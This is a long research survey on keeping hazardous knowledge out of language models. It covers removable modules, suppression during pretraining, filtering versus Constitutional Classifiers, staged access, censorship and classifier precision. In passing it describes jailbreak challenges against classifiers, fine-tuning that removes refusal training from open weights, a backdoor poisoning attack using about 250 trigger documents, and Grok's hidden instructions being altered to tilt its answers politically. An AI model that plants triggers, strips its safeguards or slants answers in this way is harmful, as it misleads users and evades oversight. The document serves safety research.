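During training, a batch of virology text runs through the core and the virology module. The batch always updates the module, and it updates the core with a probability that the developer sets (0.5 in the main test). A batch of ordinary text runs through the core and updates it. With probability 0.2, the batch also runs through one randomly chosen module and updates that too, which trains the core to work equally well with modules on or off. When the model is in use, the developer turns off the modules a user should not have. Before an open-weight release, the developer can delete them.

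The core thus still trains on virology text under GRAM. In the main test, the developers sampled virology three times as often as in ordinary training, so virology batches updated the core at least as often as they would have without GRAM. If the core still learns little virology, the likely reason is absorption, because the virology module is active during each of those updates.

To measure what a model knows, Roland and colleagues compare it with a baseline, an ordinary model trained on everything:

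compute ratio = (training the baseline needed to reach this model's loss) / (the baseline's full training)

A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as the baseline did 60% of the way through its training.

The main test used models with 800 million parameters, and each module had 49 million. The core data was 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, program code and general scientific papers. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and programs in Lisp contributed about 40 million tokens each. Lisp, a rarely used programming language, stood in for a company's private code. The general and specialist papers were prepared in the same way so that the results would reflect differences in knowledge, not formatting.

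The researchers compared five versions of the GRAM model, one with only the core and four with one module each, against five models trained separately on filtered data. GRAM performed about the same as filtering on the core data, on the domain each version kept and on the domains it lacked. They then fine-tuned every version on about half a million tokens from each missing domain. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering, while a model unlearned by entropy maximisation recovered most of what it had lost.

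The margins are clearer in an experiment with 26-million-parameter models trained on children's stories, where four story topics served as the sensitive domains.

| Method | Core | Kept topic | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separately filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Entropy maximisation | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

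A ratio of 0.77 is consistent with good removal, because most of the language in a story about aliens also occurs in other stories. Models never trained on the topic did no worse. One prompt described a boy called Samuel who wakes to a whirring noise outside. The GRAM model continued the story with a small, glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

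The tests on stories also varied how often sensitive text updated the core. When it never did, the ratios were 0.88 on kept topics and 0.69 on removed ones. They rose to 1.04 and 0.89 when it always did. The module therefore takes over part of the learning even without masking, but masking accounts for much of the separation. Adding more modules weakened the separation a little, with the ratio on removed topics rising from about 0.65 to 0.74 as the number of topics rose from 4 to 20.

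Roland and colleagues then trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger filtered models fell further behind the baseline on the removed domains but stayed close to it on everything else, and GRAM followed the same pattern. They suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which they can learn from any text, whereas more of what a large model learns about virology comes only from virology papers. They trained only one model per method at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. At 5 billion, GRAM's score on the domain it kept was suspiciously high. They traced this to a change in how that run combined gradients, which had made the extra sampling of sensitive text unnecessary. A comparison at 200 million parameters suggests that the change hardly affects removal.

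GRAM showed its largest advantage over filtering at 400 million parameters, when the researchers hid the labels on half the data. Unlabelled batches ran through and updated the core and all the modules. GRAM's ratio on the removed domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, while its core ratio was slightly lower (0.96 against 0.99). In this test, as in the Spanish one, passages lost their labels regardless of content. A real classifier tends to miss unusual-looking passages, such as a lecture transcript full of errors, and these may resemble the labelled text too little for a module to absorb them.

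### The saving, and a simpler rival

GRAM's single run used no more compute than ordinary training, because the researchers shortened it slightly to make up for the added parameters. If a frontier run cost $170 million, GRAM would produce five versions for that price, while five filtered runs would cost $850 million. The saving grows with the number of versions, so a developer who wants only one filtered model saves nothing.

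The modules also work in combination. Four modules that can each be on or off give 16 versions of the model. Its performance on virology held steady with all four on, although it had never trained with all four on at once.

Another option that takes little compute is to filter once and teach the missing subjects afterwards, as Rathi and Radford suggested. Roland and colleagues tested this by training a model on the core data alone and then training a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, on each domain. At 800 million parameters, this matched both GRAM and separate filtering, again for the compute of one run. But the adapters interfered with one another when several were on, and with half the labels missing, the method removed no more than filtering did (0.85). The adapters look like the better choice for a developer who has good labels and never needs to combine domains, because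 they leave pretraining unchanged.

Anthropic, where some of the GRAM researchers work, calls the results preliminary. The method has not been used in any production model, and Anthropic is "not sure it ever will be". AE Studio, which developed GRAM with Anthropic, reports in its newsletter *GRAM momentum edition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since named the research as one of the promising ways to make open-weight models safer.

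### Suppression during pretraining

*DETER*, published in November 2026, aims to make the forget domain harder for an attacker to teach the model afterwards, rather than to store the knowledge where a developer can delete it. Glarou and Jaggi start from a filtered corpus and train the model to be bad at the forget domain while it learns everything else.

Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as the forget domain and biology as its closest neighbour. They used a classifier to rank the documents in a corpus of educational web pages by medical content, then removed the most medical ones until they had taken out 20% of the tokens. They pretrained normally on the rest, but after every 50 steps they inserted one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text. This adds about 2% to the number of training steps.

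Gradient ascent can wreck a finished model, but when Glarou and Jaggi used it during pretraining on their smallest model, it did better than all six alternatives they tried, including entropy maximisation. They suggest that while gradient ascent pushes the model away from medical predictions, the ordinary pretraining steps keep restoring useful predictions elsewhere.

An essential technical choice was whether the two kinds of step shared the running averages of past gradients that the training software uses to shape each new step. In a model with 113 million parameters, the loss on biology abstracts rose by 25.6 with shared averages but by only 0.57 with separate ones. General loss was almost the same in both cases.

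To test resistance, the researchers fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
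| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning as filtering alone, and its advantage grew with each increase in size. The barrier is still very low in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens are 0.010% of the model's pretraining tokens, and training on them would take a single H100 chip about half a minute at the speed assumed earlier. On medical exam questions, DETER kept an advantage over document filtering throughout a longer attack, but token filtering had caught up by the end.

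DETER also damaged knowledge of neighbouring biology, though less than some other methods did. In the largest models, DETER raised the loss on correct answers to biology questions by 0.59 relative to the unfiltered model, compared with 0.44 for document filtering alone, 1.01 for token filtering and 1.13 for RMU. The loss on medical questions rose by 4.09 with DETER and by 1.27 with document filtering alone. The gap between DETER and document filtering on biology was much larger in the smallest model, where DETER raised the loss by 1.01 and filtering by 0.49. Part of the improvement with size may be because the researchers used gentler suppression steps in the largest model.

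Timing affects the balance between resistance and damage. In a 521-million-parameter model, delaying suppression until 60% of the way through pretraining raised resistance from 13.5 to 16 times that of filtering, but the loss on biology questions also rose, from 0.70 to 1.02 above the unfiltered model's. Glarou and Jaggi suspect that early in training a model has not yet separated medicine from neighbouring subjects, and that larger models separate them sooner.

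DETER depends more on its classifier than GRAM does. If the classifier misses a medical document, the document goes into ordinary pretraining, and if it ranks a harmless document as highly medical, the model is trained to predict that document badly. DETER also produces only one version of the model. A developer who wanted to restore medical knowledge for trusted users would have to overcome the same resistance as an attacker, although at 2 million tokens that would not take long.

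### What the developer must decide in advance

SGTM, GRAM and DETER require the developer to choose the domain before pretraining begins, so they cannot help with a danger discovered only after training. They suit domains whose risks developers already know, such as virology and cyberattacks. For anything else, the developer must still choose between unlearning and retraining.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, loosen this requirement by making every source removable. They trained a model with a billion parameters on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others, and a random number generator used each article's title to pick 100 neurons from the pool. Two articles share 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 of these neurons on average. Updates from different articles interfere with one another in the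 shared neurons, so a fact that appears in only one article is stored in that article's own neurons and can be removed by turning those neurons off.

The result closely matched a model retrained without the article. It lost the facts found only in that article and kept those that other articles also contained. Gradient ascent and NPO, applied after ordinary training, removed both kinds of fact at about the same rate.

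This approach is promising for deletion requests from people or publishers. It is less suitable for hazardous knowledge, which accumulates over many documents, because the shared neurons learn whatever recurs across sources. Grouping documents by topic before training can help. In a second experiment, Ghosal and colleagues treated all seven Harry Potter books as one source and removed them together. But a later request must match a group the developer defined before training, and the researchers describe handling other requests as an open problem.

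All these methods need some labels, even if absorption reduces the number. Roland and colleagues also accept that when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method.

Roland and colleagues also do not know whether post-training a GRAM model to follow instructions would preserve or erode the separation between core and modules. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied gradient routing during post-training, but they used removable parameters to collect unwanted behaviour rather than facts.

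Nobody has published a test near frontier scale. The largest GRAM model had 5 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens, which takes 3 × 10²¹ operations by the standard formula. That is about an eighth of the compute for O'Brien and colleagues' filtering baseline, and roughly 1/33,000 of 10²⁶ operations, the upper end for most of Anthropic's models. The SGTM and GRAM studies also judged removal by how well a model predicts text. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small for WMDP to give meaningful results, so we don't know how much deleting a module would lower a capable model's score on hazardous questions.

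## The case for leaving the knowledge in and controlling its use

Filtering, unlearning and removable modules all aim for a model that lacks hazardous knowledge. A company that runs its model on its own servers can instead let the model learn virology with everything else, then check each conversation and block the harmful ones. Supporters of this approach argue that a capable model would never be reliably ignorant of hazardous subjects, and that trying to make it so would remove knowledge that scientists need.

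### Why Anthropic did not rely on filtering

In early 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained publicly why the company had decided not to use filtering as its protection against chemical and biological weapons. Wei acknowledged filtering's main advantage, which is that if a model doesn't know the dangerous material, an attacker gains little from a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) or from stealing the model's parameters.

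However, Anthropic found that removing only text directly about such weapons had relatively small effects on what its models could do in these fields. Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved those results, but probably only by removing text on a very broad range of biology and chemistry. It wasn't clear to Anthropic that the lower risk would justify the loss to science. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools instead of relying on what they learned in training.

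The small effect of narrow filtering is plausible, because much of what a weapon-maker needs is ordinary expert virology that never mentions weapons. Wei gave no figures, but Anthropic had published some in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained pairs of models on filtered and unfiltered data. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on tests of harmless abilities.

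Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points that the model scored above chance. Chen and colleagues described this as an encouraging 33% reduction, but a company that needs assurance that its model won't help with weapons could call it small. The unfiltered model scored so close to chance that the experiment can't show how much a filter would take away from a frontier model.

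Wei limited the argument to chemical and biological weapons, and did not rule out filtering data on subjects with little legitimate use outside a small field, such as research on how to control AI systems.

### Whether Anthropic filtered Claude Opus 4

A commenter in the online discussion of Wei's post said Anthropic had already tried this on a released model, Claude Opus 4. According to the commenter, the company filtered some weapons data out of the training data to keep the model below its threshold for stricter protections, but the model did not end up conclusively below it.

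Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model supports the second half of this account but not the first. Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold. It listed "several data cleaning and filtering methods" for the training data, including deduplication and classification, but did not specify what the classifiers looked for. The chapter on weapons tests mentions no filter. O'Brien and colleagues count the card among developers' imprecise statements about filtering. The claim about Opus 4 may well be true, but it is weak evidence that filtering fails, because nobody outside Anthropic knows what the filter removed or how the model would have scored without it.

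### O'Brien's reply

Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, answered Wei in a personal capacity. He welcomed the account but thought people should see more evidence before changing their minds about filtering. He asked whether Anthropic had used a simple keyword list or several stages of filtering, and how much dangerous knowledge the models had lost compared with closely related harmless knowledge. He also asked whether the company had tested its models with textbook questions or realistic tasks, and whether it had run the broader experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. Wei's prediction that effective filtering would ruin the models for science depends heavily on the answers.

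One of his questions was about the text that replaces what a filter removes. Suppose biology makes up 4% of a corpus and the filter removes a quarter of that biology. If the developer fills the gap with average web text, biology falls to about 3% of the corpus, and the model will be worse at all of biology because it has read less of it. O'Brien reported that replacing the flagged documents with extra general biology had prevented most of this damage in his team's models. Chen and colleagues kept the number of documents equal by drawing on a larger pool, but do not describe matching the subjects.

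Like Rathi and Radford, he proposed training a copy of the filtered model further on the removed text and offering that version only to trusted users. In his plan, these would be people who register in advance, such as working biologists. The general version, with knowledge of biology up to perhaps first-year doctoral level, would serve more than 99% of users.

Neither side has settled the matter. Wei could draw on experiments that outsiders cannot run, but published no data. O'Brien's evidence is public but comes from 6.9-billion-parameter models and multiple-choice questions. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better in larger models, which supports O'Brien, but their models were even smaller than his. O'Brien's group wanted to study how filtering scales but lacked the computing power, and he urged Anthropic to publish its results if it had already studied this.

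### What a filtered model can look up

O'Brien and colleagues had already tested part of Wei's argument about tools. They took the abstracts of 1,000 papers from the WMDP forget set and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be answerable by an expert who hadn't seen the abstract, and hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model then answered the questions with and without the abstracts.

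When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model. This is to be expected, because finding an answer in a passage takes general reading ability, which the filter doesn't affect. Models with circuit breaking answered badly even when the answer was in the prompt. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on hazardous papers before supplying the abstract, every defence failed, including filtering and circuit breaking combined.

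The test was easier than a real attack because each question depended on one fact, and the researchers supplied the passage that contained it. Someone planning a weapon would have to find the right papers, notice which ones are mistaken and combine dozens of steps. A model with no background in virology might not know what to search for. The result therefore shows that a filtered model can use hazardous text it is given, but not that a search engine would restore everything the filter removed.

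O'Brien and colleagues add that if information is easy to find, a person can search for it directly, so the model contributes little. A trial reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 suggests that a model can contribute more than this. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. The ratio between the scores, 2.53, was below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, but close enough to worry the company. All participants made errors that would have caused their plans to fail.

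The model clearly added something that the web alone did not, but the trial can't show whether the gain came from facts stored in the model's parameters or from its skill at finding and organising information. Filtering would reduce only the gain from stored facts. To separate the two effects, a developer would have to repeat the trial with a filtered and an unfiltered frontier model, giving both the same search tools.

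If skill at research accounts for most of the gain, the developer needs to stop the model from misusing what it finds, either by training it to decline or by monitoring it. The filter would be unnecessary only if these methods never failed, though some of Wei's readers concluded that a developer with reliable methods could do without it. A filter also gives a monitor more to observe. If the model has to look up a virology protocol on the company's servers, the logs contain a search query and a retrieved page, not just the answer it would have given from memory.

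A company can also use retrieval to control who gets the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest storing dual-use information in a database that the model can consult only when talking to a trusted user. The company could then update or withdraw the information without retraining the model.

### What a model can infer from the remaining text

Even without tools, a model may work out a fact that the filter removed. In an early demonstration, *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on statements that gave the distances between known cities and an unnamed one, identified only by a code number. No single statement revealed which city it was. The fine-tuned model could then name the city as Paris and answer questions about it, such as what people there commonly eat, without writing out any reasoning.

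Together, the distances are enough to identify the unknown city. Each one places it somewhere on a circle around a known city. Two circles cross in at most two places, and a third distance usually shows which one is right. During training, the model lowers its loss on all the distances at once if it treats the code number as another name for Paris. A filter that judges each document separately would have found nothing to remove, because no single distance identifies the city.

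Treutlein and colleagues found similar results with other hidden facts. A model trained on the outcomes of single coin flips could report whether the coin was biased, and one trained on the inputs and outputs of a function could write its definition. But such inference was unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated structures, though GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans later found a sharp limit. They taught models pairs of invented facts in separate documents, such as who a person's spouse is and where that spouse was born. Asked where the person's spouse was born, the models did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately, but generally succeeded when they could write out their reasoning first. This limit offers less protection now because current models routinely reason at length before they answer.

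How far this undermines filtering depends on the kind of knowledge. A model cannot deduce a laboratory measurement unless the remaining text determines it. General principles and the reasons for choosing one method over another are easier to reconstruct. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, which suggests that larger models do not routinely fill such gaps. But all of these experiments used models far weaker than the frontier models of late 2026, so a very capable model might still reconstruct much of what a filter removes.

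### How classifiers control a model that has the knowledge

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the alternative the company adopted with Claude Opus 4. Separate language models, called Constitutional Classifiers, check the user's messages and the main model's replies, and can stop a reply partway through. The developers first write a "constitution" that lists prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that may be legitimate but are close to dangerous ones. They then generate artificial conversations of each kind and train the classifiers to tell them apart. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

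Slower, more accurate classifiers review conversations afterwards. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find weaknesses. When somebody reports a new jailbreak, a language model writes many variations of it, and the company trains the classifiers to recognise them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that simpler fixes often take between one and ten days.

The design relies on Anthropic's expectation that a person with basic scientific training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. A trick that works once would be of little use to such an attacker, who would need a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that reliably gets detailed answers to most questions in the field.

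Anthropic tested how hard such a jailbreak is to find by inviting the public to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an earlier version of the classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got past them on all eight. The fastest of the four took an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. Anthropic scored the successful answers by how many of the important details they contained, and they averaged 4.8 points across the eight questions, compared with 7.0 for a model without safeguards.

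The gap in detail is less impressive than it looks, because the attackers usually moved on once an answer passed. On one question, the passing answers scored higher than the unprotected model's. Anthropic warns that the classifiers it deployed were smaller than those in the challenge and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they may be easier to defeat.

The main drawback for users is that harmless requests get blocked. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first prototype refused far too often, but an updated version raised refusals by only 0.38% and needed moderately more computation. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on a newer system, nobody got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Even so, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* states that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust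 defences.

Two weaknesses would remain even if the classifiers caught every long conversation. Anthropic concedes that its protection is weaker where a small amount of guidance is enough, because one successful jailbreak may then cause the harm. The classifiers also don't protect against theft, since someone who copies the parameters gets the model without them, along with any knowledge the developer left in. To make theft harder, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems and requires two people to authorise sensitive actions, but it designed these measures to stop attackers other than states. A state that stole a model trained on filtered data would at least have to teach it the missing subject.

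### Staged access

Some users have good reasons to ask about things the classifiers block. Anthropic can exempt an organisation from certain classifiers after checking that it is legitimate, has basic security measures and has followed the usage rules. Anthropic still monitors these users and can switch the classifiers back on. Exemptions serve the same purpose as O'Brien's pair of models but require only one model and a change of settings.

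In 2026 Anthropic extended the idea from individual requests to whole models. In April, citing a leap in Claude Mythos Preview's ability to hack, it gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. On June 9 it launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. According to its June announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

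Controlling use suits hacking knowledge better than filtering does, because defenders look for the same flaws in a program as attackers do. A model that had never learned to find those flaws could not help repair them. A company that controls access can give defenders a head start. However, people the company has not vetted, such as independent security researchers, may get worse answers to legitimate questions.

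### Why this fails for open-weight models

These protections all depend on the company controlling the computer that runs the model. A person who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the classifiers, which are separate programs. The developer receives no logs, so it cannot notice a jailbreak or suspend a user, and it cannot patch copies on other people's machines. Refusal training comes with the parameters, but a little fine-tuning removes it. O'Brien made this point in his reply to Wei, arguing that people can reasonably disagree about filtering for models like Claude only because these models have other safeguards.

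Most of the protection a developer can provide for an open-weight model therefore depends on what its parameters contain. Filtering the training data also leaves a gap, because the owner of a downloaded model can let it look up what was filtered out, and no monitor will see this. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues argue that limiting the risk from open models also requires measures outside the model, such as monitoring how people use them.

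Open models also limit how long a company can protect the public by controlling its own model. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. If that gap persists, staged access gives defenders roughly half a year before a model of similar ability is available to everyone, unless the developers of open models remove the capability before release.

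O'Brien and colleagues think filtering training data is also useful in closed models, as a second layer of defense behind classifiers that sometimes fail. If testers cannot elicit a dangerous ability even by modifying the model, that is strong evidence that the model lacks it. Testing a classifier can't provide this evidence, because it only shows that the attacks tried so far failed.

### The censorship objection

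So far the disagreement has been about which method protects best against misuse by users. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, worry instead about misuse by the people who control the models. They argue that methods for preventing harmful outputs work just as well for suppressing political facts, and that governments and companies already use them this way.

The examples cover every stage of development. Chinese companies compile keyword lists to remove politically sensitive text from training data. China's internet regulator reportedly requires a set of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them about political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of President Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because an output filter caught it. In the United States, changes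 to the hidden instructions of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok appear to have shifted its answers towards Musk's political views.

Ball and Hackemann compare how easily each method can be abused. Filtering pretraining data takes a great deal of computing power and expertise, but it changes the model most deeply. Controls on a running model take few resources and are easy to alter, but their effect is superficial. Unlearning, which Ball and Hackemann do not assess separately, would presumably fall in between, since it requires access to the model's parameters but far less computation than pretraining.

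The risk of censorship does not clearly favour leaving the knowledge in. A company that controls use through classifiers could redirect them to a new subject within days, as could a government with power over the company. But the suppressed information remains in the model, and a user may still get it out. Ball and Hackemann describe a libertarian view in which jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance", much as virtual private networks help people get around internet censorship. Effective filtering or unlearning would remove that protection, because no prompt could bring the knowledge back. That permanence is attractive for weapons knowledge, but it makes removal worse than a classifier when the missing knowledge is the history of a massacre.

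Removing material from training data can also affect models developed outside the censor's country. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers when prompted in Simplified Chinese, because state control had shaped the Chinese text available for training. The models' developers had not intended this.

The best reply is that censors do not depend on this research. A government can ban foreign models, as China does, and can already censor well enough with keyword lists and refusals. Holding back better removal methods would hinder censors only slightly, but developers of open-weight models would lose one of their few defences against the spread of weapons knowledge. Ball and Hackemann call for audits, disclosure and competition between models rather than an end to the research, so that no single developer decides what people can find out.

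The reply is convincing about whether to do the research, but less so about how developers should use it. People are much less likely to notice that a model has never read about a subject than that a government has banned a chatbot, because the model may just give a vague or mistaken answer. A developer could reduce this problem by publishing which subjects and how much text it removed, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

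## Can the undesired data be found and separated?

A developer who wants to remove a subject first has to decide which text belongs to it. Filtering requires sorting every document in the corpus, removable modules require labels for at least part of the corpus, and unlearning requires a set of examples.

Undesired text is easier to find when it has a fixed format, as email addresses do, or a distinctive vocabulary, as pornography does. Hazardous knowledge is harder to isolate because harmless research uses most of the same words. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" content before pretraining a language model. It leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work.

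### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of removed documents that were really undesired. Recall is the share of undesired documents that the filter removed.

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of undesired documents removed, FP (false positives) the number of harmless documents removed, and FN (false negatives) the number of undesired documents missed.

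Shilov and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the *Deep Ignorance* filter, which they say had 44% precision at 98% recall and removed over 8% of the training data. They attribute these figures to a classifier, but O'Brien and colleagues report them for the keyword list, the filter's first stage.

Suppose such a filter removes 8.42 million documents from a corpus of 100 million. At 44% precision, about 3.7 million of them are hazardous and the other 4.7 million did not need to be removed. If those 3.7 million are 98% of the hazardous documents in the corpus, the filter has missed about 76,000.

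A developer can usually gain recall by giving up precision. Tice and colleagues did this when they removed text about AI systems from a corpus. Their keyword rules flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. The resulting models did about as well as others on tests of ability, but the researchers called the approach probably unsuitable for production. There is good reason to favour recall, because teaching a model more later is much easier than making it forget, as OpenAI explained in *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a 2022 account of how it filtered images for its image generator.

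### Why test scores do not carry over to a corpus

O'Brien and colleagues tested the keyword list on two sets of documents. The first contained scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, and precision was 58%. The second added 7,664 web pages that the language model Llama 3.3 70B had labelled, and precision fell to 44%.

The researchers took all of these pages from those the keyword search had already flagged, so the 1,027 hazardous pages automatically counted as found and the 6,637 harmless ones as false alarms. Including more of these harmless pages would have lowered precision further. The 98% recall also doesn't cover hazardous web pages with fewer than two of the keywords, since the test contained none.

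Llama's labels give a better estimate of the keyword list's precision on the web. Llama labeled 8,538 of 74,865 flagged pages hazardous, or 11.4%. The second-stage classifier gives a similar estimate. At a threshold of 0.5, it would have removed 0.94% of the web documents, about a ninth of what the keyword list removed. The two estimates are not independent, because the researchers trained the classifier partly on Llama's labels.

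The table applies both precision figures to the 8.42 million removed documents, and shows how much the number missed depends on recall.

| | Precision 44% | Precision 11.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents removed | 3.7 million | 0.96 million |
| Harmless documents removed | 4.7 million | 7.5 million |
| Hazardous documents missed, recall 98% | 76,000 | 20,000 |
| Hazardous documents missed, recall 90% | 410,000 | 107,000 |

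Precision also depends on how common the undesired text is. A classifier that catches 96% of hazardous documents and wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones has a precision of 96% on a test set that is half hazardous. In a corpus of 100 million documents where one in a thousand is hazardous, the same classifier flags 96,000 hazardous documents and about 4 million harmless ones, so its precision is 2.3%.

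### Anthropic's 2025 experiment

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic compared six methods of recognising text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method that used the least compute searched each document for a list of dangerous names and measured how densely they occurred. FastText, which used slightly more compute, learned from labelled examples which words and pairs of words indicate harm.

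Another method used two language models, one of them specialised in harmful text. If that model predicted a document much better than the ordinary one did, the document probably contained similar material. The remaining methods relied on a written constitution, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do. The researchers either put the constitution in a prompt to Claude 3.5 Sonnet or fine-tuned a much smaller model on labelled examples.

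They had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they made some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. A version without refusal training wrote harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. The researchers scored each classifier by F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

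The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers used the small model. They also tried combining it with a second classifier, either the list of names or the prompted Claude. They then pretrained models on the filtered corpora.

Adding the list of names did not consistently help. Adding the prompted Claude, the classifier with the best test score, made the filter ineffective. The model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on questions about weapons than the model trained on unfiltered data.

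Chen and colleagues suspect, plausibly, that real web pages differed too much from the synthetic test documents. A classifier could do well on their test by distinguishing answers to WMDP questions from answers to school and college science questions, but a web page may mix both kinds of material or discuss a weapon without explaining it. The researchers also suggest that harm is easier to learn from labelled examples than to specify in a prompt.

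They chose the small fine-tuned classifier alone. Filtering with it lowered the model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of the model's lead over guessing. Mathematics results were noisier than those on the other tests of harmless ability, improving at some thresholds and worsening at others.

The results support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that they can effectively separate harmful from harmless data, because the model kept two-thirds of its lead over guessing after filtering. The filter may have missed hazardous pages, or the model may have answered from ordinary science, and the experiment cannot show which. The researchers read samples of the flagged documents and found that the samples matched what they wanted to remove, which is evidence of good precision but does not measure recall.

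The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* had an F1 of 0.61 on its harder test set, yet filtering with it brought a model's score on the completion version of WMDP-Bio down to chance. A high F1 is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful filter. F1 is more informative when the test set resembles the corpus to be filtered. Rathi and Radford tested their classifiers on documents from the web collection they were going to filter, and found that those with higher scores filtered better.

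Rathi and Radford got their labels from language models far more capable than the ones they trained. A frontier developer can't do this, because no existing model is much more capable than the one it is about to train. A weaker model may still be good enough, since recognising a virology protocol is easier than devising one, but Rathi and Radford leave open how capable the labeller needs to be.

### What a model learns from the remnants

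A model can learn something from the documents a filter misses, even if they are a tiny share of the corpus. OpenAI built GPT-2's training data from web pages and removed those not in English, but *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) reports that the model could still translate French. The researchers found about 10 megabytes of French in roughly 40 gigabytes of filtered text, or 0.025%. Earlier work on learning to translate without paired examples had typically used about 500 times as much French.

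GPT-2 scored 11.5 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations, when translating from French into English. This beat several systems designed for translation, though the best such system scored 33.5. From English into French, GPT-2 scored only 5, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent.

The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-2's strong command of English. A model can apparently combine the little that remains of a removed subject with what it has learned about a related one. A filtered model that has still learned general biology may be able to do the same with virology. But the filter largely worked, since GPT-2's French was too poor to be useful.

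More recent evidence comes from data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to change a model's behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger but behaved normally otherwise.

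One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. That model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not dilute the effect. In another test, the researchers planted a trigger that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Success again depended on the number of poisoned documents, though further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

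If hazardous documents worked the same way, a filter would have to be extraordinarily accurate. A corpus with H hazardous documents, of which the model can safely see at most n, requires a recall of at least

1 − n / H

In the illustrative corpus, H is about 3.8 million at 44% precision. With n = 250, the filter would need a recall of 99.993%, or 99.9993% if the corpus were ten times larger with the same share of hazardous documents.

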